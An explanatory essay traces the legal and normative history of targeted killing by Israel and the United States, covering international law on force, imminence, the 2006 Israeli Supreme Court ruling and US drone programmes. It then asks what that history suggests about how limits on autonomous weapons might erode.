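# How Targeted Killing by Drone Became Routine, and What That Suggests About Limits on Autonomous Weapons

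## What targeted killing is, which law governs it, and how norms change

Targeted killing is a state's deliberate killing, without a court process, of a person it has selected in advance and does not hold in custody. States have used poison, rifles and bombs, but since 2000 the best-known means has become the armed drone, an uncrewed aircraft whose operators may be thousands of kilometres away. Until 2001 most states, including the United States, publicly condemned the practice, and those that carried it out generally kept quiet about it. Two decades later, *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices* (Bode, 2023) listed eight states that appeared to do it regularly: the United States, Israel, Britain, Turkey, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Libya and the United Arab Emirates. Some of them defend it openly.

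Over the same period, militaries have automated more of the work of finding and attacking targets, and governments have spent years at the United Nations discussing whether to ban or restrict weapons that do this without a person's decision. Nobody can know in advance whether such limits would last. Some scholars study targeted killing alongside autonomous weapons because it is a recent case of a condemned way of using force becoming ordinary.

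### Two definitions and an example

Several later writers build on a definition from a 2008 book by the international lawyer Nils Melzer. As Bode quotes it, targeted killing is lethal force attributable to a subject of international law (in practice a state), used "with the intent, premeditation and deliberation to kill individually selected persons" whom the attackers do not physically hold. *Killing Norms Softly* (Banka and Quinn, 2018), a study of American practice, defines it as the deliberate killing of an identified individual specified in advance by officials, with the approval of an authorised part of the government but "without independent judicial process". Neither definition mentions drones, but Melzer's excludes the killing of prisoners, and Banka and Quinn's excludes executions after a trial. Banka and Quinn also make the bureaucratic process of naming a target and approving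 the killing part of the definition.

Both definitions cover the following hypothetical killing. A man called Daro plans bombings for an armed group and lives in a town in state B. Intelligence officers in state A propose him as a target, a committee approves the proposal, and a drone crew follows his car for three days and then destroys it with a missile.

If Daro instead dies on a hillside when A's soldiers return fire at whoever is shooting at them, that is an ordinary battlefield attack, because nobody selected him as a target. *The transformation of targeted killing and international order* makes the same distinction between anonymous killing and selecting a person for his position or conduct.

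Or suppose a drone crew sees four armed men loading a truck at a compound that the group uses, attacks them because their behaviour fits a pattern linked to militants, and learns a week later that one of them was Daro. An attack like this, on people whose identities are unknown, is called a signature strike. Banka and Quinn's definition excludes it because it covers only an "identified individual". It is less clear whether Melzer's definition does, since the crew did pick out these four men, though not by name.

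Assassination is harder to separate from targeted killing. If Daro were B's defence minister, almost everyone would call killing him an assassination, and Banka and Quinn observe that the word has historically been least disputed when the victim is a prominent figure in a foreign government. In everyday speech, though, it covers any planned political killing of a chosen person outside the courts, which would include killing Daro the bomber. Lawyers look at whether the target was a combatant, how far he was from the fighting, and whether the killers used treachery. A government that tells its critics it carries out targeted killings, and therefore not assassinations, has assumed what it needed to prove. It is more useful to describe the act in neutral terms and then ask separately whether it was lawful and whether it was right, as *The transformation of targeted killing and international order*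 does.

### Three bodies of law

A drone strike is lawful only if it satisfies every body of law that applies to it. Heyns, Akande and colleagues base their whole analysis on this point in *The Right to Life and the International Law Framework*, and governments often blur it. Three bodies of law apply: the UN Charter's rules on force between states, international humanitarian law (the law on conduct in armed conflict), and the human right to life. The Charter chiefly protects state B, while humanitarian law and human rights law protect Daro and the people near him. Complying with one therefore does not excuse violating another. The International Law Commission, a UN expert body, has written that a valid claim of self-defence does not excuse breaches of humanitarian law or of the human rights that states may never suspend. B's government also cannot waive Daro's rights, because they belong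 to him.

The Charter comes first because the missile has to enter B's territory. Article 2(4) prohibits the use of force against other states. The ban does not apply if B consents, but Heyns and colleagues hold that the state's highest authorities must give that consent freely and before the strike. It need not be public. A provincial governor or a friendly intelligence chief cannot give it, and once B withdraws it, A must stop unless A has another justification.

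Without consent, A must either have authorisation from the UN Security Council or be acting in self-defence under Article 51. Self-defence requires an armed attack, and the International Court of Justice has held that only grave uses of force count as one. A's response must also be necessary and proportionate to the aim of halting or repelling the attack. So A may not kill Daro to punish him for last year's bombing, because the Charter forbids armed reprisals. A must also report the action to the Security Council. Failing to report does not make a lawful strike unlawful, but it can suggest that A doubted its own claim of self-defence.

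A further difficulty is that Daro's group is not a state. Before 2001 it was doubtful at best that a state could act in self-defence against an armed group whose attacks no government had directed. The International Court of Justice rejected this in 1986, and in 2004 it again implied that Article 51 concerns attacks by states. Yet nearly all governments supported the American and British response in Afghanistan to the attacks of 11 September, and many states have since used force abroad on the same basis. Heyns and colleagues conclude from this practice that the law appears to have changed, though they note that academics still dispute this. Even if the law has changed, A would have to show necessity, which in their view means showing that B is unwilling or unable to stop the group itself.

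Humanitarian law applies only if there is an armed conflict, and A cannot create one by declaring it. For a conflict to exist between a state and an armed group, the group must be organised, with something like a command structure and the capacity to plan operations, and the violence must be more intense than riots or scattered attacks. A single drone strike will rarely be enough. If A is already fighting Daro's group in state C, A may want to count that violence and treat the strike in B as part of one conflict that follows the group wherever it goes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets humanitarian law, did not accept that a worldwide conflict of this kind existed with al-Qaeda. Heyns and colleagues add that allied or sympathetic groups outside the same command do not belong to the same party, so A cannot count their violence.

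If a conflict does exist, whether A may attack Daro depends on what he does. The ICRC's reading allows A to attack him at any time if his continuous function in the group is to take a direct part in the fighting. A man who plans and directs bombings probably meets that test. A man who only recruits, raises money or makes propaganda remains a civilian, and loses protection only while he takes a direct part in hostilities. An act counts as direct participation if it is likely to cause military harm or harm to protected people, causes that harm directly, and is intended to help one side against the other. In case of doubt, A must treat him as a civilian. Even if Daro is a lawful target, a strike on him may be unlawful. If his car is outside a school, for example, A must take precautions, and it may not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

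The human right to life is much stricter. Outside armed conflict it governs alone, and A is in roughly the same position as a police force. Its agents may kill intentionally only to protect life from an imminent threat, and only if lesser means, such as arrest, would not be enough. Killing Daro as he drove home from the market would almost never meet that test, whatever he had done the year before. The right still applies in armed conflict, but the International Court of Justice has judged killings in war by the standards of humanitarian law. On this approach, a killing that humanitarian law permits does not violate the right. Lawyers disagree about how far this approach applies to conflicts with armed groups, and about whether a state has any obligation under this right to a person in a town that it does not control and can reach only with a missile.

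Much of the argument about targeted killing concerns whether there is a war, because a state at war may kill someone for being an enemy fighter, but in peacetime it must show that he is about to attack.

### Imminence

The word "imminent" is important in the law of self-defence. Article 51 refers to a case where "an armed attack occurs", and some states and lawyers hold that force before that moment is always unlawful. Most of the debate starts from an older and looser rule. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. In 1842 the American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, no moment of deliberation". In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General similarly concluded that a state may act first if the attack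 is imminent, nothing else would deflect it, and the response is proportionate.

If Daro has loaded a van with explosives and it leaves tonight, the attack is imminent on almost any reading that allows a state to act first. If he has only spoken of wanting to attack A one day, an attack is not imminent, and a strike on him would be preventive. The case is harder if he has organised three bombings in two years and is surely planning a fourth, but A does not know when. A can see him by drone today, but perhaps not next week. Under Webster's test, A should probably wait. *The transformation of targeted killing and international order* recounts how American and British decision-makers have argued that the old criteria need widening because terrorists prepare in secret and give no warning.

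This argument has some merit, since a bomb in a garage is harder to see than an army massing on a border. But if "imminent" comes to mean that a person would attack whenever he could, the test no longer has anything to do with time, and every committed member of the group always meets it. Heyns and colleagues warn that force aimed at removing a long-term threat amounts to "perpetual warfare". They also point out that human rights law has its own imminence requirement, which a state does not satisfy just by meeting the Charter's. Schmidt and Trenta (2018), in *Changes in the law of self-defence?*, treat the argument over drones and imminence as one about changing norms as well as law.

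### How norms grow and die

A norm is a shared expectation about how a given kind of actor should behave. Some norms are also law. Breaking a norm has consequences, even if the violator only has to explain the violation. Frequent violations do not by themselves show that a norm is disappearing. Shoplifting is common, but the norm against it remains strong because shoplifters hide what they do and hardly anyone defends it.

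Scholars therefore judge whether a norm is changing by looking at what violators say and how others react. Banka and Quinn set out a typology by the political scientist Vincent Keating, in which a state that breaks a norm can do so openly without excuse, claim that it has complied, argue that the norm should change, or conceal the act. If A had killed Daro and denied it, A would have conceded that the killing was wrong. Announcing that Daro posed an imminent threat would have kept the rule but changed its meaning. This is norm transformation, in which the norm still stands but forbids less than before, and Banka and Quinn find it in the American ban on assassination. Norm erosion is a broader weakening, in which violations become more frequent, justifications thinner and objections fewer.

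Reactions are harder to interpret, mostly because governments so often say nothing. Some lawyers take silence about another state's strikes as acceptance, while others deny that it proves anything about the law. Bode thinks silence only adds to the uncertainty. That seems right, since a government may keep quiet because it agrees, needs the attacker's help, or hopes to carry out such strikes itself one day. Bode also thought that too few states practised targeted killing in 2023 to show a general shared understanding, and she noted that the United States and Israel still accounted for most of it.

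The standard account of how a norm comes into being is the life cycle that Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink proposed in 1998. It has three stages:

1. A norm entrepreneur, for example a campaign group or a sympathetic government, proposes the norm and tries to persuade others.
2. A critical mass of states accepts it, and broad acceptance follows.
3. States internalise it, to the point where they comply almost without thinking.

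In 2009 Ryder McKeown, writing about American policy on torture, described the sequence in reverse. It starts with a norm that nearly everyone has internalised. Revisionists inside a government begin to depart from it through what he called "quiet changes in policy away from compliance". Once the change comes to light, revisionists and defenders of the norm fight over it in public debate and within state institutions. The defenders may win, but if the new practice gains wide acceptance, the old norm loses its legitimacy and expires. Several scholars add that a war, a revolution or an economic crisis can trigger or speed up such changes.

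A new norm begins with public argument, whereas an old one begins to break down when officials write a memo that few people see. By the time the public starts to argue about it, the practice it prohibited may have been going on for years.

### Norms that nobody argued for

In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) argued that the usual models of how norms emerge pay too much attention to public deliberation and too little to practice. Bode has since distinguished norms that arise from public argument, in conferences, treaties, speeches and legal opinions, from those that arise from repeated practice that nobody has to defend publicly. The practices she describes in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* (2023) are the routines of designing weapons, training people to use them and operating them, much of which happens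 out of public view.

Suppose that software proposes targets to an air force and that busy officers take about twenty seconds to check each one. New officers learn the job from them. After a few years, twenty seconds is the normal length of a check, although no minister chose that figure and no lawyer justified it. An officer who wants ten minutes looks slow or difficult. Bode and Huelss (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality*, distinguish what people think is right from what they think is normal, and argue that each shapes the other. They also point out that public debate about a weapon usually lags behind its use. Armies used anti-personnel mines widely from the Second World War, but public discussion of them began in the 1970s, and the treaty that banned them dates from 1997.

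A critic could object that this definition of "norm" covers any habit. The test for customary international law is stricter, since a practice counts only if states follow it because they accept it as law. Bode grants that the practices she studies do not meet that test. She claims only that they change what states treat as appropriate, which can in time weaken the law's power to restrain states. Her claim is also hard to check because secret practices leave few records. When a hidden routine becomes known, a reasonable way to tell whether it had become a norm or was only a habit is to see whether officials defend it as proper or drop it in embarrassment.

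### From drones to autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The surroundings and a generalised target profile trigger the strike, so the user cannot determine in advance exactly who or what the weapon will hit (ICRC, 2026). With Daro, by contrast, the officials started with a particular person. How people use a weapon can also affect its classification. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement on such weapons, describes a missile that can recognise tanks. Under American definitions, the missile is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out one tank and fires at it, but it can count as autonomous if the operator sends it to circle over an area and find a tank for itself. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets while a person formally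 approves the attack. Human control is the degree to which a person understands, decides on and can stop a particular use of force, so formal approval alone does not establish how much control the person has. In the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode says that the human who remains in the process "may not have the necessary situation awareness in the moment".

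If targeted killing by drone became routine because states repeated it, widened the legal exceptions and met little resistance, then limits on autonomous weapons are likely to weaken for the same reasons. Haas, a researcher at ETH Zurich, examined in 2017 how autonomous weapons might come to be used for targeted killing, and thought international regulation was unlikely to prevent it.

The inference from drones to autonomous weapons could fail because the account of drones is wrong or too simple, or because the two practices differ in a way that matters. The dispute over targeted killing concerns whom a state may kill, while the dispute over autonomous weapons concerns how far a machine may make that choice. Bode herself sees a difference in how the norms formed, largely through public legal argument for targeted killing and largely through unspoken practice for human control. Deciding between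 these possibilities requires examining what the state did in particular cases, how it justified the act, who objected, and who then copied it.

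## Israel from 2000: the first open policy and the court ruling that set conditions

Israel had killed chosen enemies for years before 2000, mostly without admitting it. In a letter to Prime Minister Ehud Barak, Human Rights Watch (2001) cited twenty killings by Israeli undercover units that it had documented in 1993. In thirteen of them, the victims were neither armed nor wanted, and officials had failed to investigate and prosecute.

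The change came during the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in September 2000. On the morning of 9 November, an Israeli helicopter fired three missiles at a car in Beit Sahour, near Bethlehem. They killed Hussein Abayat, an organiser in the armed wing of Fatah, the leading Palestinian faction. They also killed two women in their fifties who were waiting for a taxi, and wounded nine other people. The army itself announced the strike. It reported an accurate hit and listed shootings in which Abayat had allegedly taken part, but did not mention the two women (Amnesty International, 2001). The general in charge of the region told reporters that such decisions came from high levels of the army and the government.

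Drones do not explain this new openness. Abayat died in a helicopter attack, and an officer told Israeli radio that December that snipers did most of the killing.

Israel admitted the policy but still denied some of the killings. Two weeks after Abayat's death, a bomb in the headrest of a borrowed car killed Ibrahim Bani Odeh, an activist in the Islamist movement Hamas. The army suggested that a bomb he was making had gone off. His cousin later confessed at a Palestinian trial to lending him the car on the instructions of Israeli intelligence. By late 2001, though, Prime Minister Ariel Sharon was boasting, The Independent reported, that hardly a day passed without success in "striking at the murderers".

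### The justification

The legal argument came from Colonel Daniel Reisner, who headed the army's international law branch. In October 2000 he told Amnesty International that the situation was somewhere between law enforcement and armed conflict. By mid-November he was saying that Israel had identified the people attacking it as combatants and could therefore target them. In January 2001 he told Amnesty that the situation was an armed conflict, citing 43,000 armed Palestinian police. If it was an armed conflict, the army no longer had to show that each target posed an imminent threat.

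Reisner added the practical argument that the army could no longer make arrests in Area A, the Palestinian-run enclaves where nearly all Palestinians in the West Bank lived. He also reasoned that because a war existed, Israel would not investigate the deaths or pay compensation. His department did not review individual targets.

Ministers spoke more loosely. According to Human Rights Watch, the deputy defence minister, Ephraim Sneh, announced that the security cabinet had approved operations "to prevent attacks and punish those who ordered them". He later said that anyone who had committed attacks or was planning them had to be hit. Self-defence does not cover punishment, which requires a court even in wartime. Barak's letter to the Supreme Court was more careful, referring to a person "identified with certainty as being prepared to commit an attack".

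### Who objected

Amnesty International sent a delegation, including an independent military expert, to investigate seven of the killings, in which six people besides the targets had died. The delegates concluded that Israel could have arrested some of the targets. Thabet Thabet, a dentist, health official and local Fatah leader, had often driven through territory that Israel controlled before snipers shot him in his driveway on 31 December 2000. The army said he commanded an armed cell, but Human Rights Watch found that it had published no evidence of this.

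Amnesty International also rejected the claim that there was an armed conflict. It argued that even if there were one, Palestinians who shot at soldiers would still be civilians and would lose their protection only while they were fighting. This position is demanding because it would protect a man who shoots every night while he is at home during the day. The Supreme Court later accepted that such fighters were civilians but greatly weakened the rule that they lost protection only while fighting.

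The United States, Israel's main ally, used similar language. In July 2001 its ambassador, Martin Indyk, said on Israeli television that Washington opposed targeted assassinations and regarded them as extrajudicial killings. The State Department kept to that position through the summer. In August, however, Vice President Dick Cheney told an American interviewer that Israel had some justification for striking first if it had hard evidence that someone was plotting a suicide bombing. The administration then said its policy had not changed. The United States was therefore still officially against the practice in the weeks before 11 September, although its vice president had publicly accepted the main argument for it.

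UN bodies objected as well. Amnesty International's *Israel and the Occupied Territories* (2003) cites criticism from the Committee against Torture in 2001, and from the Committee on the Rights of the Child and a UN special rapporteur in 2002.

None of this stopped the killings. The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights (PCHR), based in Gaza, counted 13 operations in the first seven months of the uprising, 26 in the next five and 30 in the seven after that. The figures in PCHR's *Assassination of Palestinians … An Israeli Official Policy* add up to 77 targets and 34 bystanders killed by the end of April 2002.

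### The judgment of December 2006

Thabet's widow was among the first to go to the Supreme Court, which ordered the government to explain its policy. But the court dismissed a broader petition in a very short judgment, stressing its limited role in reviewing how the army fights. In 2002 the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, a human rights group, filed another petition, HCJ 769/02, which the court took almost five years to decide. The ruling, usually known as the *Targeted Killings* case, is still one of the main references on whom a state may attack in a conflict with an armed group.

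The judges first held that Israel was in an international armed conflict with the Palestinian armed groups because the fighting crossed the state's borders. Many international lawyers criticised this, since they reserve that category mainly for wars between states. Classifying the conflict as international allowed the court to apply a rule from the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions that it treated as binding custom. Under that rule, civilians are immune from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

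The government argued that terrorists were "unlawful combatants", whom it could attack at any time. The court disagreed and classed them as civilians. Because civilians are immune from attack but can lose that immunity, the court could declare targeted killing neither always lawful nor always unlawful. Whether a particular killing is lawful depends on what the targeted person has been doing, and when.

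The phrase "for such time" was difficult to interpret. A man who takes part in one attack and goes home regains his immunity. But the court held that a man who has made a terrorist organisation his "home" and commits a chain of attacks does not regain immunity between them, because his rest is "nothing other than preparation for the next hostility". The army may therefore attack a regular fighter while he sleeps, although he is legally a civilian.

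The court set four conditions for any such attack:

1. The army must have thoroughly verified information about who the person is and what he has been doing.
2. It may not attack him if it can use a less harmful means, such as arrest.
3. Afterwards there must be a thorough and independent investigation into the identification of the target and the circumstances of the strike. In appropriate cases the state should compensate innocent civilians.
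4. The harm to civilians nearby must be proportionate to the military advantage.

The second condition is the most unusual, because on the traditional view a soldier in an ordinary war may shoot an enemy soldier whom he could have captured. The court's rule is closer to the one that binds police officers. In his account of the Israeli system in *Targeted Killing, Unmanned Aerial Vehicles and EU Policy* (Bhuta, Kreß and colleagues, 2013), the Israeli international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti notes that the judges did not rely on human rights law, but he thinks their requirements echo it. The third condition contradicted what Reisner had told Amnesty International in 2001, when he ruled out both investigations and compensation.

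### The conditions applied to one strike

In July 2002 an Israeli F-16 dropped a one-tonne bomb on a house in a crowded part of Gaza City. It killed Salah Shehadeh, a senior Hamas commander, and 14 civilians. The officers who planned the strike could not have consulted the court's four conditions, which were set more than four years later, but the strike is still a good test of what those conditions require.

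The first condition would probably have been easy to meet, since Shehadeh's role in Hamas was well known and the bomb hit its intended target. The second is more debatable. The court required a less harmful means only where one was possible, and arresting him would have meant sending soldiers into a dense city that Israel did not control, at serious risk to them and to the residents.

Proportionality is the hardest of the four to apply. The legal test depends on the harm that the planners expected, rather than the harm that followed. Most people would find fourteen civilian deaths excessive for one commander, but the strike could have passed the test if the planners believed that the buildings around the house were nearly empty. A commission appointed by the prime minister to examine the killing found that the planners had relied on inaccurate information and that the decision-making had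 other flaws. Most of its recommendations therefore concerned information. It said that the security service should look harder for signs that civilians are present, say what it does not know, and separate facts from assumptions when it briefs ministers. It also wanted a transcript of every deliberation. Its last recommendation allowed officials to shorten or depart from the procedures when time was short, provided that they respected the essence of the law.

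The commission that carried out the independent investigation reported in February 2011, more than eight and a half years after the bomb fell. Its original members were a retired chief military lawyer, a retired general and a retired commander from the security service that had helped to plan such operations. The Supreme Court considered them independent enough. The lawyers for the victims' families understandably refused to appear before the commission. When the chairman died, a retired Supreme Court judge replaced him.

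### Restraint or licence

Those who read the judgment as a restraint can point to the government's defeat over the legal status of suspects. The International Commission of Jurists' *Israel High Court Rules on Targeted Killings of Terrorist Suspects* stresses that the court rejected the category of unlawful combatants and that suspects remain civilians. Judges had also rarely reviewed how an army chose its targets during a conflict. The procedure became more formal too. Benvenisti describes written routines that require approval from the heads of the army and the security service, then from the defence minister and the prime minister. Legal advisers take part, whereas in 2001 the army's lawyers had not looked at individual cases.

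The same facts support reading the ruling as a licence. Targeted killing, which most governments called murder, now had a judgment, a procedure and a set of forms. Critics who had asked whether Israel could do this at all had to argue instead about whether a particular killing met the conditions, usually without seeing the intelligence. The army's chief lawyer later proposed looser rules for extensive combat in areas that Israel did not control, a description that fits Gaza. Benvenisti warns that procedure restrains very little once everyone involved shares the same idea of what is legal, and that officials may then simply "follow the script".

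Both readings are partly right, but the court's permission for targeted killing has lasted better than the conditions it set. The Shehadeh inquiry supports this, and the government's next change of position supports it more strongly.

### From conduct to membership

In May 2015 Israel published a legal defence of its war in Gaza the previous summer. According to *Targeting the Targeted Killings Case* (Shereshevsky, 2018), the document departed from the 2006 judgment on the central question of who may be attacked. The court had based its answer on what a person did, but the government now maintained that it could attack members of an organised armed group "by the sole virtue of their membership", even when they were not preparing or carrying out any military activity. It applied this to Hamas's military wing and some other armed bodies, such as its naval police, but not to Hamas as a whole.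 It also rejected the ICRC's requirement that such members have a continuous combat function.

A man who cooks for the military wing and has never planned or taken part in an attack is a civilian under the 2006 judgment, so the army may not target him. Under the 2015 position, it may kill him at any time because he is a member. Drivers and lawyers in the same organisation lose their protection in the same way. The army also has less to prove, because it needs evidence only of membership, not of anything the man has done. A list can record membership, and so can the target-recommendation software Israel later used. Both tests concern armed groups, so neither settles the legal status of the foreign leaders and scientists Israel has killed since 2020.

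Israeli military lawyers denied that they had abandoned the judgment. In interviews with two American legal scholars, they gave three reasons for interpreting it differently: Hamas had become far better organised, the idea of an "organised armed group" had gained wide acceptance only after the ICRC's 2009 guidance, and it was unfair that an army cook was a lawful target while a Hamas cook was not.

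Shereshevsky finds none of this convincing as an account of the 2006 ruling. The court decided the case a few months after Israel's war with Hezbollah, a highly organised group, but made no exception for such groups. The ICRC had introduced its concept together with the combat-function test that Israel rejected. The fairness argument has more force, because armies do claim the right to attack each other's cooks. But states that rely on it refuse to give captured members of armed groups prisoner-of-war status or a soldier's immunity from prosecution for fighting. Shereshevsky suggests that states could restore equality by protecting cooks on both sides.

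The government had little reason to fear a challenge when it contradicted its own Supreme Court because, as Shereshevsky observes, the court had deferred to it since 2009 in cases about the conduct of hostilities. The rising death toll in Gaza also gave ministers a motive to define lawful targets more broadly. Shereshevsky thinks the practice may have come before the legal position, since Israel had attacked members of the Hamas police in 2008 and 2009 on grounds that mixed membership with conduct. A UN commission of inquiry into the 2014 war kept to the conduct test. But Israel had support from foreign military lawyers, and above all from the United States, which until then had been the only state to endorse the membership test openly. Shereshevsky calls this the "Americanization" of Israel's position.

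## The United States after 2001: from an assassination ban to a standing programme

In the summer of 2001 the United States had no programme of targeted killing, and a presidential order that is still in force forbade its officials to take part in assassination. Since then American forces and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) have killed thousands of people in hundreds of strikes outside conventional battlefields, and successive governments have maintained that none of these killings was an assassination.

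### A ban without a definition

In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated CIA plots against foreign leaders such as Fidel Castro and recommended that Congress outlaw assassination by statute. Trenta (2021), in *Death by Reinterpretation*, describes a precise proposal that covered attempts, conspiracies and killings by proxies, and protected officials of insurgent forces and political parties as well as of governments. The ban would lapse only in a declared war or when the president used force in accordance with the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on sending troops into combat.

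President Gerald Ford headed off the statute by issuing an executive order in February 1976. Under the order, no government employee could "engage in, or conspire to engage in, political assassination", but it defined none of these terms. Trenta found that the White House left them vague on purpose to avoid constraining later presidents. Jimmy Carter dropped the word "political" in 1978, and Ronald Reagan reissued the ban in 1981 as part of Executive Order 12333. Because the ban is an executive order and not a statute, a president can change it, or change how his lawyers read it, without telling anyone outside the government.

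Banka and Quinn argue that the ban nevertheless held firmly until 2001, and their best evidence concerns Osama bin Laden. After al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in 1998, President Bill Clinton authorised the CIA to capture bin Laden, and to kill him if he resisted. CIA officials and lawyers later told the commission on the 11 September attacks that they could have killed bin Laden only during a credible attempt at capture. One senior officer said he would have refused a direct order to kill him. But these witnesses were explaining why bin Laden had survived, so they had some reason to stress the rules.

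Trenta, who worked in the Reagan archives, thinks that officials had already stripped the ban of much of its force by the end of the 1980s. When the CIA's director, William Casey, wanted to train Lebanese teams to attack terrorists, he told his general counsel to find "a legal way to do it". The resulting opinion held that the ban did not apply to counterterrorism and protected only heads of state. In 1986 American aircraft bombed the compound of a head of state, Muammar Gaddafi of Libya. Government lawyers reasoned that a leader at a military target has no immunity, and that the United States was defending itself against an "ongoing pattern of attacks". In 1989 an army lawyer, Hays Parks, wrote that even covert force against a terrorist organisation was not assassination if the United States used it in self-defence.

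The two accounts differ most sharply over a car bomb that killed eighty people in Beirut in March 1985. Banka and Quinn describe it as the unapproved act of a prospective Lebanese contractor, which led Reagan to cancel the plan. Trenta attributes it to a team that the CIA had trained and counts it as a breach of the ban. Even in his account, the ban had some force, because the CIA's deputy director objected that the agency could not kill terrorists while the order stood, and Casey had to overrule him. By 1989, American lawyers had most of the arguments they needed to justify a standing programme, but no president had yet set one up.

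### September 2001 and the strike in Yemen

On 15 September 2001 CIA director George Tenet proposed to President George W. Bush a campaign to hunt and kill members of al-Qaeda and associated forces anywhere in the world. Bush agreed. The CIA drew up a list of about two dozen leaders, and Tenet obtained permission to add names without going back to the president. Bush acknowledged in his memoirs that this was "a significant departure from America's policies over the past two decades".

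Bush did not repeal the ban. A congressman's proposal to overturn the relevant parts of it drew fourteen co-sponsors but went no further, and the administration did not need it. Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, recalled that Bush issued a further order in early 2002, on the reasoning that "it's not an assassination, it's war". An anonymous official told a reporter that the exemption for self-defence was a "legal fabrication to save face".

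Armed drones became available at the same time. A CIA surveillance drone had once spotted bin Laden in Afghanistan, but the Pentagon needed five hours to prepare a missile strike and he got away. An armed drone removed that delay and put no crew at risk. A week before the attacks, Tenet had thought it would be "a terrible mistake" for the CIA to operate one. Banka and Quinn believe that the United States would probably have carried out targeted killings without drones, since special forces were preparing for them, but that drones gave officials a reason to read the rules more loosely.

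The first strike outside a conventional battlefield came in Yemen on 3 November 2002. It killed Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi, whom the United States suspected of planning the bombing of the warship USS *Cole* in 2000, and five other people. Senior CIA and military officials approved it under their delegated authority, without asking the president. In the week of the strike, the US government was still declaring its opposition to Israel's targeted killings. Yemen's government had agreed to claim responsibility for the strike, but Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defence, praised it on CNN as "a very successful tactical operation", which caused a diplomatic crisis. Almost ten years passed before another senior official discussed a targeted killing on the record.

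The UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, Asma Jahangir, wrote to ask about the strike. The United States replied that military operations in its armed conflict with al-Qaeda lay outside her mandate, according to *Analyzing the Legality and Effectiveness of U.S. Targeted Killing* (Blank, 2023). The Israeli army's chief international lawyer had taken the same step in January 2001.

### Pakistan, and the problem of counting

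The programme grew slowly at first. Its second strike killed the Taliban leader Nek Mohammad in Pakistan in the summer of 2004. The Pakistani government claimed the attack as its own and called the idea of American involvement "absolutely absurd". By one count that Banka and Quinn cite, Bush authorised nine strikes outside conventional combat before his last year in office and thirty-six during that year.

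Barack Obama authorised more strikes in 2009 than Bush had in eight years, and in 2010 there were 128. The first strike of his presidency, three days after he took office, hit the wrong target and led to a tense exchange with the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, about how the agency vetted its attacks. Obama had criticised both detention without trial and the harsh interrogation of prisoners, and killing suspects avoided both. Hayden and a senior CIA lawyer, John Rizzo, thought that this partly explained the new administration's enthusiasm for strikes. Both men had served under Bush, and neither could point to anyone saying so openly.

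The government published no totals until July 2016. Until then the figures came from outside groups, chiefly the *Long War Journal*, the New America Foundation and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which compiled them from press reports and other sources.

| Who counted | President and area | Strikes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Long War Journal* | Bush, Pakistan | 46 | not given here |
| New America Foundation | Bush, Pakistan | 48 | 399–540 |
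| New America Foundation | Obama, Pakistan | 353 | 1,934–3,094, including 129–162 civilians |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | Obama, Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen | 563 | 384–807 civilians |
| US government | Obama, 2009–2015, outside areas of active hostilities | 473 | 2,372–2,581 combatants and 64–116 civilians |

The organisations that track drone strikes nearly agree on how many Bush ordered in Pakistan, but they are much less certain how many people were killed. The New America Foundation's highest estimate of deaths in Pakistan under Obama exceeds its lowest by more than a thousand. The Bureau's lowest figure for civilian deaths is more than three times the government's highest. The government's figures stop a year earlier, but too few civilians died in that last year to explain the difference.

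A better explanation is that sources disagree about who was a militant. The totals include signature strikes on unidentified people, which outsiders cannot reliably separate from attacks on named people. In 2013 Kenneth Roth, the director of Human Rights Watch, argued that for signature strikes the Americans seemed to rely heavily on whether a man associated with suspected militants and whether he carried a gun. Many men there routinely carry guns. A militant's driver or cook associates with militants every day, but Roth counted him as a civilian. If an analyst mistakes such a man for a fighter before a strike, officials may well repeat the mistake when they count the dead.

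### War, self-defence and Anwar al-Awlaki

The domestic legal basis was the Authorization for Use of Military Force, which Congress passed within a week of the attacks with one member opposed. It allowed the president to use force against the organisations and persons responsible. Successive administrations read it as covering "associated forces" too, although that phrase is not in the text.

A vote in Congress cannot settle what international law allows, so the government also claimed to be in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda wherever the group operated. Blank explains that most US allies accepted that there was a war in Afghanistan and Iraq, but thought strikes elsewhere were closer to law enforcement. By 2013 Roth was arguing that al-Qaeda could mount only sporadic attacks through loosely linked cells, and that this was no longer a war.

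In 2010 Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, said that the United States was acting either in an armed conflict or in legitimate self-defence, which gave the government an answer to critics who denied that it was at war. Only the self-defence argument required it to show that an attack was imminent, and officials began to interpret that word more loosely. In September 2011 John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said at Harvard that other countries increasingly recognised the need for "a more flexible understanding of 'imminence'". Hayden, by then out of office, said that no government agreed with the American rationale "except for Afghanistan and maybe Israel".

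Two weeks after Brennan's speech, a CIA drone in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born preacher whom officials described as an operational leader of al-Qaeda's branch there. Another American, Samir Khan, died with him. Two weeks later, another strike killed al-Awlaki's sixteen-year-old son, also an American citizen.

A Justice Department paper that leaked in 2013 set out when the government could lawfully kill a US citizen who was a senior operational leader of al-Qaeda. A high-level official had to conclude that he posed an imminent threat, capture had to be infeasible, and the operation had to respect the law of war. The first condition was weak. A man could meet it if he had recently been involved in activities that posed such a threat and nothing suggested he had given them up. The government did not need "clear evidence that a specific attack" would take place in the immediate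 future.

Daro, the imaginary planner of bombings from the first section, would meet this condition on any day. It depends on what sort of man he is and what he has been doing lately, and he would stop meeting it only if he renounced his cause and American intelligence noticed.

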